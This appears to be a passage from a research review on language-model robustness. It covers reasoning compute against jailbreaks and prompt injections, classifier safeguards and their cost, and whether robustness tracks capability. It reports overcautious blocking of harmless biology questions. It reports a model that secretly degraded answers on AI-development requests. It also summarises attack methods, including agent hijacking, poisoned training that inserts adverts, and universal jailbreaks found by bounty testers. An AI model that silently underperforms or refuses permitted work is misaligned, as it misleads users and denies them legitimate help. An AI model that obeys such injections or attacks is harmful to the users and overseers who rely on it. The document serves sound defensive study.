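How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A secret key is leaked as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, and dangerous instructions are as useful there as in the final answer. The steepest fall is for injections, where it matters least because an injection usually has to change what the model finally does. Wu and colleagues accept that a malicious phrase in the reasoning is less of a concern in that case. A model might even repeat an injected order while deciding to reject it.

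Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the problem. Some models call outside tools, such as a search engine or an email program, while still reasoning, so a bad intermediate step can do harm before the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls. One model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no real tools, so this is only preliminary evidence about commercial agents. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, they made both o1-preview and o1-mini reveal theirs at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

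### When the model misreads the picture

Longer reasoning protected o1 much less against attacked images than against attacks in text. On images altered to fool another company's chatbot, it lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that this is because extra compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Under this hypothesis, a model that has already had adversarial training should gain the most from extra compute.

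One of their examples shows the mechanism, which is that reasoning can't recover information missing from the image description. They showed an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, to three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The model without adversarial training described "a colorful abstract representation of a person swimming". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which received only this description, chose "seashore" as the label whether it reasoned briefly or at length. The model with the most adversarial training described a black bird that might be a duck. Given that description, Claude answered wrongly after a little reasoning and correctly after more.

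They also asked the three models to classify 200 attacked pictures and the unaltered originals, either answering at once or reasoning first:

| Adversarial training | Clean, at once | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, at once | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the adversarially trained models gained significantly on attacked pictures. This table alone is weak evidence for that, because the model without adversarial training gained 6.5 points and the lightly trained one 9.5, a difference of six pictures out of 200. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained only 0.5 and 5 points, which strengthens the case.

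The difference was clearer when the attacker could compute gradients through the model and change each pixel value by up to 64/255. McDonald and colleagues used more compute in a crude way, by repeating a sentence in the prompt that contradicted the attacker's target. Five repetitions raised the average number of attack steps needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained model, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. With a pixel limit of 16/255, repetition also helped the lightly trained model, raising its average from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, because a smaller attack leaves the image closer to the training data.

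If RICH is right, reasoning doesn't always replace adversarial training, and the loss of accuracy on clean pictures returns. With reasoning, the model given heavy adversarial training is 9.5 points less accurate on clean pictures than the model given none, and 28.5 points more accurate on attacked ones. By the break-even formula used earlier for image classifiers, it makes fewer errors overall only if an attacker alters more than a quarter of the pictures. Other differences in training may explain some of the loss on clean pictures.

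A kind of adversarial training that takes less compute may avoid most of the loss. McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained only the part of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model that processes images, using one machine with four GPUs. They added a term to the training objective to preserve performance on clean images. Every version that kept its clean performance became more robust when it reasoned for longer, whereas the original model gained little.

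### Reasoning effort in 2026 models

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) used text requests whose harmful aim was not stated outright. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave a safe reply 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high, a large benefit with diminishing returns. Any reply short of full compliance counted as safe, so these figures include some partly harmful replies.

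For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, they also report the average length of the reasoning:

| Effort | Characters of reasoning | Safe replies | Failed to recognise the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% |

Each extra thousand characters added about 32 percentage points between low and medium effort, but only about 8 between medium and high. This benefit seems to conflict with the flat results on harmful requests in 2025. The law analogy may explain the conflict, since the underlying requests clearly broke the rules and the model needed reasoning to detect the violation. But Fu and colleagues warn that their analysis of the reasoning cannot prove that better recognition caused the whole improvement.

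Figures for Anthropic's Claude models, which let users turn extended reasoning ("thinking") on or off, do not consistently show this benefit. According to VentureBeat's account of the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards on, prompt injections against its browser agent succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking on and never with thinking off. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives success rates in computer-use tests of 0.43% with thinking and 0.39% without. For the older Sonnet 4.6, the rates are 12.0% with thinking and 14.4% without. These figures are second-hand, and a model that already resists nearly every attack has almost no room to improve. Still, they give developers little reason to pay for longer reasoning as a defence against injections on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

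In some settings, reasoning makes models less robust. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning made one commercial model easier to hijack in nearly every test, perhaps because the model became better at carrying out complicated injected instructions. Reasoning also doesn't reliably remove a fault planted during training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), models trained on tampered data inserted unwanted advertisements about 80% of the time, however long they reasoned.

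### What a million queries cost

Suppose reasoning tokens cost $10 per million. Raising the reasoning from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens adds 7,000 tokens, or 7 cents, to each query, and $70,000 to a million queries. At $2 per million tokens, the total would be $14,000, and at $25 it would be $175,000. At 100 tokens per second, each user would also wait 70 seconds longer.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many queries are attacks (a share *a*), how far the extra reasoning lowers the attackers' success rate (*d*), and how much harm a successful attack does (*H*). The spending pays for itself when

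$$a\times d\times H \;\ge\; \text{extra cost per query}$$

Let the extra reasoning cut the success rate from 30% to 5%, so that *d* is 0.25.

| Share of queries that are attacks | Successful attacks prevented per million queries | Harm per success that justifies $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,500 | $28 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | $2,800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.25 | $280,000 |

An assistant that handles bank transfers could easily meet the second threshold, and a homework helper probably couldn't.

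Because returns diminish, the developer should also check each increase separately. Suppose that in the middle row, the first 3,000 extra tokens cut the success rate from 30% to 10% and the last 4,000 cut it from 10% to 5%. The first increase costs $30,000 and prevents 20 successful attacks, or $1,500 each. The second costs $40,000 and prevents five, or $8,000 each.

If reasoning also improves ordinary answers, robustness costs less. If users value that improvement at 5 cents per query, only the other 2 cents is the cost of robustness, and the threshold in the middle row falls from $2,800 to $800. If they value it at 7 cents or more, robustness costs nothing extra.

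The developer can save more by using extra compute only on queries that are more likely to contain an attack. Prompt injections arrive in outside material, such as web pages and emails, and the developer knows when a model is reading it. If 5% of queries involve such material and all the attacks are among them, the bill falls to $3,500 and the threshold to $140. Jailbreaks are harder to single out this way because any user may attempt one.

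Extra reasoning for ten million queries would cost $700,000. A popular product would soon exceed that number of queries, and a single round of adversarial training at the same price would then be cheaper if it gave equal protection. Extra reasoning suits products with few queries or high stakes, and developers who can't retrain the model they use. Separate screening models are also a recurring expense, but they may stop the same attacks for less.

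The calculation includes harm to everyone. If the victim is neither the user nor the developer, both may choose less reasoning than the calculation justifies.

### Robustness that comes with better reasoning

Some researchers use the word "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. Zaremba and colleagues concede that their work could attract this criticism, since longer reasoning makes a model more capable. They reply that success on their kind of test does not simply follow from capability, and that more capable models tended to do worse on similar tests in earlier work.

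Longer reasoning, like pretraining, fails Hendrycks and Mazeika's test for safety research because developers already pursue it to improve general capabilities. This failure doesn't settle whether robustness is distinct from general capabilities, since a single method can improve both.

Ability and robustness don't always improve together, which is better evidence that they are distinct. With reasoning, one of McDonald and colleagues' large models gained 5 points on clean pictures but only half a point on attacked ones. Results for newer models are also mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is broadly more capable than Opus 4.8 and better at resisting prompt injection. But Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol,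 hardly better than the 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Better reasoning is therefore not enough to predict how well a model resists attack.

Developers will not necessarily supply as much reasoning as robustness needs. They have a commercial reason to let a model think for a long time about a hard mathematics problem, but summarising an email takes very little thought. A developer who wants fast, cheap summaries will set the reasoning effort low, even though the email may contain a prompt injection. More reasoning would barely improve the summary, so the developer would be paying for robustness alone.

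## What safeguards cost in deployed language models

Longer reasoning uses the main model's own computation as a defence. A developer can instead leave the main model unchanged and add a safeguard classifier, a separate model or probe that screens prompts and answers and can block them. The classifier can be much smaller than the model it protects, so it needs less computation, but it will block some harmless requests. Anthropic has measured how much computation classifiers add and how often they block harmless requests on real users' traffic, which experiments on small open models can't do.

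### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built its first system of this kind:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.
2. Have a language model write example prompts and answers of each kind, then translate, reword and disguise them to imitate jailbreaks.
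3. Fine-tune one small model to classify prompts and another to classify answers.
4. While the main model writes, re-estimate after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stop the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

A lower threshold stops more attacks and blocks more harmless requests, so the developer chooses the refusal rate to some extent.

The system is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Someone without training would need many correct answers in a row to make a weapon. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, they would get all ten about 0.6% of the time.

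The paper is known for three results, though no single system achieved all of them: no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attacks, a refusal rate 0.38 percentage points higher, and 23.7% more computation when answering.

| System, January 2025 | Subject | Refusals on real traffic | How Anthropic tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% of traffic | People attacking it for rewards |
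| Improved method | The same | About 1.74% | A sample of the attacks on the prototype |
| Improved method | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Automated attacks |

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, and they submitted 113 reports. No report showed an attack that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused 44% of its traffic, which is too much for a usable product.

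The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 sampled conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, with a margin of error of roughly 0.17 points. The 23.7% figure is for the same chemical-weapons system, which blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also report that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

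### How a cheap first screen saves computation

Further testing revealed attacks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation than the previous system.

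They then added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, with a first screen that detects whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology.

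Let the larger classifier cost one unit per exchange. The small one costs about a third of a unit and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}+0.10\times 1=0.433,\qquad\text{of which the first screen takes}\qquad\frac{1/3}{0.433}=77\%$$

Running the larger classifier on every exchange would take 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 5.4, because they compare against the original exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier accounts for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade.

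After this change, escalating less traffic could save little more. Even if the first screen escalated nothing, compute would fall only from 0.433 to 0.333, so any larger saving required a first screen that used less compute.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses the activations that the main model computes anyway while writing its answer:

$$p(\text{harmful})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

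Here *h* is the list of activations for the current token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the total into a probability. For an open model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe for this job is awkward because each label describes a whole conversation, while the probe has to classify an unfinished one. A harmful conversation may open harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues nearly removed this penalty by giving most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it.

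In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they miss fewer attacks than either does alone.

Since the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute is now about 0.055 units, an eighth of 0.433, which matches the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. Multiplying 8 by 5.4 gives roughly the fortyfold saving in the paper's abstract.

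That reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most computation of the four systems. Relative to the previous system, the reduction is about 29-fold, so if the previous system added 23.7% to the computation for each answer, the new one would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the previous system with different classifiers and used it to protect a different Claude model.

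### Which refusal rates are comparable

| System | Computation relative to previous system | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

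Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the rebuilt previous system to 0.050% with the final one. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost seven-eighths, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals, from a small sample, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged during a month of traffic, by classifiers that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final system refuses slightly more often than either of the two versions before it.

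Neither figure is strictly a false-positive rate, because some flagged queries are real attacks. The 0.05% also leaves out harmless requests that the main model refuses on its own.

Still, one flagged query in 2,000 is a very low average rate. A service that received ten million queries would block about 5,000. Circuit breakers, by contrast, made small open models refuse between a third and five-sixths of harmless but borderline questions, though the questions in such tests are chosen to be the hardest cases.

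### What the attackers achieved

In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to develop, and no universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness they measured. With so few successes, chance could explain much of the difference. Testers making 198,000 attempts would find at most one high-risk jailbreak about 48% of the time if the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, and about 12% of the time if it were as vulnerable as the previous system. The rules also changed between rounds, with testers of the later systems getting practice questions, different rewards and four new target questions.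 The results therefore give no sign that robustness fell when computation did, and only weak evidence that robustness rose.

The previous system did worse than the 2025 results suggested. Testers found four universal jailbreaks against it, taking an average of 27 hours for each. That system refused few enough requests to be usable, unlike the prototype that had survived the earlier attacks.

Public bounties also don't attract every capable attacker. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, which no participant in the programme had done. They don't say whether the same experts attacked the final system, so the lack of known universal jailbreaks for it gives only an upper bound on its robustness, as does robust accuracy measured with one set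 of attacks.

Some successful attacks make the main model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of graduate-level science questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 32.3% when the questions were disguised using one method from the attacks and 49.0% using another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

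### Fallbacks and restricted access in 2026

Anthropic's strongest models now come in two versions with identical weights. The Fable version is open to anyone and has extra classifiers for dangerous subjects, while the Mythos version has fewer restrictions and is limited to vetted organisations. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable model usually answers it and the user gets a notice, so the user loses the stronger model's help on that request but still gets an answer.

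*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June launch announcement, reports that these safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. The earlier system's 0.05% rate counts queries rather than sessions, so the two figures don't imply a hundredfold increase. If a session contains 20 queries and each has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, 4.9% of sessions will include at least one fallback. The rate per query would then be five times that of the earlier system.

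Some increase is unsurprising, because the new classifiers cover far more topics. They screen for cyberattacks, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic said it screened biology so broadly because it could no longer rule out that skilled attackers would benefit from the model's help with research, and because dangerous research often resembles medical research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

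Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". The company estimated that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. By August it had rewritten the biology constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

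Anthropic also loosened the cyber restrictions. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, promises users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change rather than a better classifier, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. The announcement also describes the 60% as a fall in false positives, which is a different measure because interventions include attacks that the classifier was right to stop. Requests for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, still go to a weaker model.

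Anthropic writes in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in cybersecurity. The company chose a "wider safety margin" because Fable 5.1 is more skilled. If other developers do the same, better classifiers won't necessarily reduce the number of harmless requests blocked, because each more dangerous model will start with a wider margin.

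Because Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share the same weights, comparing their scores gives an unusually direct measure of the ability lost to safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The safeguards are the only known difference between the two, so they appear to have lowered the score by about five points. Most of that loss presumably fell on tasks that resembled cybersecurity work. On tests of cyberattacks, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when they trigger. Customers who need those skills for defence get none of the newer model's advantage.

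Such comparisons may overstate the loss, because Anthropic might not have released an unrestricted version to the public. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the realistic alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. By that comparison, the safeguards let most customers have a better model sooner, although a biologist gained very little from the launch.

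The safeguards also reduced privacy. Anthropic required business customers to let it keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so it could look for false positives and new attacks. Some of those customers had previously used Claude under agreements that Anthropic would store none of their data. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began offering eligible customers an exemption while it prepared a system that stores the data on the customer's own servers.

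### Who gets blocked

Fallbacks were spread unevenly across subjects in an outside test of Fable 5, apparently from before the August update. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

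Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, and the overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester picked. But the difference between 15 out of 15 in one subject and none out of 45 in three others is too large to be chance. The classifier was reacting to biology as a topic, much as Anthropic's description of the launch suggests.

Journalists got similar results. According to Silicon Canals, tests by The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable 5 redirected the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a complaint from Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that the model refused the single word "Hello". He was using Claude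 Code, which can send a model other material along with the user's message, so the classifier may have reacted to something besides the greeting.

Security staff can get models with fewer cyber safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but their organisation must be approved in advance. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, understood from reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had tried to respond to an incident with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. He blamed Hugging Face for not having applied to the program. The case also suggests a weakness in verified access, since defenders may not realise they need it until they are under attack. When Mythos 5.1 launched, access was limited to a set of organisations in the United States.

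An average refusal rate doesn't show how refusals are distributed among users. Suppose biologists account for 2% of a service's sessions, and the classifiers interrupt all of those sessions and no others. The service could truthfully report that its safeguards trigger in only 2% of sessions. If the same number of interruptions were spread randomly across all sessions, each user would be interrupted about once in 50 sessions and might hardly notice. When the interruptions all fall on biologists, the whole profession has a reason to switch to a competitor, and people whose work could do a great deal of good lose access to the model.

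### Measurement by the developer

Outsiders cannot check the 0.05% or 5% figures because only Anthropic can see its production traffic. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the Norwegian research institute Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable the company's reporting was but did not test the models.

Outsiders who do run tests can easily measure the wrong model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when a classifier passed a prompt to Opus 4.8, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Users also can't infer much about Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics, because classifiers do most of Fable 5.1's blocking.

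One restriction on Fable 5 meant the system could deliberately weaken its answers, without telling users, when they asked for help developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that critics thought a tool should either do what it is asked or make clear that it won't. The programmer Simon Willison writes that Anthropic soon apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback. A standard over-refusal test would have missed the hidden restriction because it counts refusals, and the model still answered.

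### A guarded service and an unguarded model

Screening with classifiers can make a service hard to attack without making the model behind it more robust. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to plainly harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. With its safeguards off, the model turned known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 98.0% of trials. Fable 5.1 has the same weights and therefore the same abilities, so the classifiers are the public's main protection.

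That protection depends on the surrounding software working correctly. During the prototype's bounty programme, one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The apparent jailbreak was due to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The low cost of screening therefore applies only to models that stay on the developer's own servers. Developers who publish a model's weights can't rely on screening, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier. For those developers, the relevant costs are still the ones measured when training changes the model itself.

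## Whether robustness rises with capability across models

Two systems with the same weights can differ in how hard they are to misuse, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do, but that pair might be an exception. If more capable models were usually harder to attack, developers would gain robustness from ordinary progress, and the claim that robustness is distinct from capability would be weak. Researchers compare many models to test whether robustness rises with capability.

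Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison of robustness and capability across models in *Safetywashing*. Hendrycks and Mazeika were in the group, and the paper turns their call for safety progress that outpaces capability into a statistical test. The group distrusted purely verbal arguments about whether scaling improves robustness, because there are plausible ones on both sides. Scaling might solve the problem, since a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't be fooled by tiny pixel changes, but attackers also become more capable, so a smarter model may gain no advantage over them.

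### One capability score for each model

The test for language models has five steps.

1. Collect the scores of 26 open chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense.
2. Rescale each test so that the models' scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Combine the 12 scores into one capability score per model.
4. Run the same models on a safety test, scored so that higher means safer.
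5. Check how closely the ranking by capability matches the ranking by safety.

Step 3 uses principal component analysis. If *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the rescaled score of model *i* on test *j*, the capability score is

$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,z_{ij},\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_{j} w_j^2=1$$

The method picks the weights *w<sub>j</sub>* that spread the models' capability scores as widely as possible. Models that do well on one of the 12 tests tend to do well on the others, so this single score captures 70.8% of the variation across all of them. It ranges from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mistral's much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

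Step 5 uses Spearman's rank correlation. If there are *n* models without ties, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage and call anything below 40% low. Capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues use ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

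| Test of robustness | Where the difficult inputs come from | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | People wrote questions that fooled the leading language models of the time | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, rewordings and other changes that fooled the older models BERT and RoBERTa | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Word changes optimised against newer chat models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 prompt templates that people had used against chatbots | −31.4% |
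| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |
| GCG | Strings of tokens that a gradient search found | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet, 8/255 | Pixel changes computed for the classifier under test | −41.8% |

Results for training compute were similar. On the 21 models with known or estimated compute, the correlation was 86.1% for ANLI and between −9.2% and −22.5% for the three sets of jailbreaks.

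### Why fixed hard examples track capability

ANLI and AdvGLUE contain ordinary questions with correct answers, selected or altered to fool particular older models. A newer model has different weaknesses that nobody has searched for, so it mostly needs to understand the question to answer correctly. Ren and colleagues checked this with GLUE, the test that AdvGLUE alters. Scores on GLUE's unaltered questions correlate 61.7% with capability, about the same as scores on AdvGLUE, so the alterations did not make scores less correlated with capability. Similarly, better image classifiers recognise more of the photographs in ImageNet-A.

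PGD instead computes a new change for each classifier. An improvement in recognising photographs doesn't help if the attack then finds whatever weakness remains.

The jailbreaks were also a fixed collection, so they need a different explanation. Ren and colleagues took them from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks. These were transferred attacks, developed against other models, as the ANLI examples were. But the correct response to a jailbreak is a refusal, and any model that can produce text can refuse. Whether it does depends on what the developer trained it to do and on whether it recognizes the disguised request as harmful. Greater ability can even help the attacker, because a model has to be able to follow a complicated prompt before it can comply with it.

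Rule-following also correlates less with capability when a user pushes against the rules. The correlation was 57.8% on IFEval, which tests plain instructions, but 16.1% on scenarios in which a user tries to talk the model out of its rules.

### The image result describes a trade-off

Ren and colleagues calculated the −41.8% figure for PGD almost entirely from adversarially trained classifiers, so it may not show that better image classifiers are easier to attack in general. Their text gives 63 adversarially trained classifiers, while their list has 64 classifiers, including one ordinary network. Of the 64, 52 are versions of four network layouts, and most of those 52 were adversarially trained with budgets that range from tiny to large.

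The sign of the correlation between clean and robust accuracy depends on whether the models differ mainly in the strength of their adversarial training or in the resources used to build them. Hou and Liu's five versions of one CIFAR-10 network lost clean accuracy and gained robust accuracy at every increase in the training budget, so the rank correlation between the two is exactly −100%. On RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, however, the most robust models also have above-average clean accuracy.

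The PGD figure is therefore better evidence that robustness is costly than that it is distinct from capability. Ordinary classifiers are stronger evidence that it is distinct, because they became more accurate for years but gained almost no robustness to PGD and similar attacks.

### Jailbreak resistance in newer models

The jailbreak correlations are also uncertain. If the 26 models were independent, the approximate 95% intervals would be −0.70 to −0.04 for TAP and −0.61 to +0.13 for GCG. The real uncertainty is larger because eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen1.5. All 26 date from early 2024 or before and have downloadable weights, so the results don't describe today's models or the services with added safeguards that most people use.

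Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar test on newer models, including commercial ones. They measured capability with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA, a set of science questions. To measure jailbreak safety, they put 50 forbidden requests into three published templates and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The correlation between capability and jailbreak safety was +0.08 across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. When they added 20 more models, it rose to +0.34, with a 95% interval from +0.03 to +0.60.

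The rise from +0.08 to +0.34 may be chance, since the interval for the change runs from −0.14 to +0.69, which includes zero. The work is a preprint, and Wang and colleagues call all of its analyses exploratory because they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results. They also use their own data to warn about small samples. Two of their safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

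Noise in the jailbreak test probably doesn't explain the weak link with capability. When the researchers split the requests into random halves, the models ranked almost identically on both, with an average correlation of 0.94. The templates are a more serious limitation because they date from 2023, and developers have had years to train against them. Half of the 22 models originally tested refused every request in the best-known template.

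Two public competitions used fresher attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in simulated jobs, such as shopping assistant or medical clerk. The organisers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. Models with higher GPQA scores tended to resist more of these attacks, but with large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

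The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an R² of 0.097 for this tendency, meaning that capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, confirms that the trend is slightly positive, so the correlation is √0.097, or +0.31, close to the +0.34 in the 2026 preprint. The institute calls its result "minimal correlation", while the preprint gives an interval that excludes zero. Both descriptions are fair, because there is probably some positive relationship among recent models, but it is too weak to predict how well a particular model will resist attack.

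The second competition tested whether attackers could hide instructions in the material an agent reads and also hide the result from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks in about 271,000 attempts. Success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The paper concludes that a model's family and training methods affected its robustness more than its raw capability did.

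The link looks stronger in a small test of open models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent harmful requests to eight models, both plainly and inside eleven known kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe replies by 7.6 percentage points, from 11.1% to 18.7%. For the three models with 31 billion weights or fewer, the increase was about 21 points. If the average counts all eight models equally, the five larger ones together got no worse under attack. Maple and colleagues call the difference tentative because they tested so few models.

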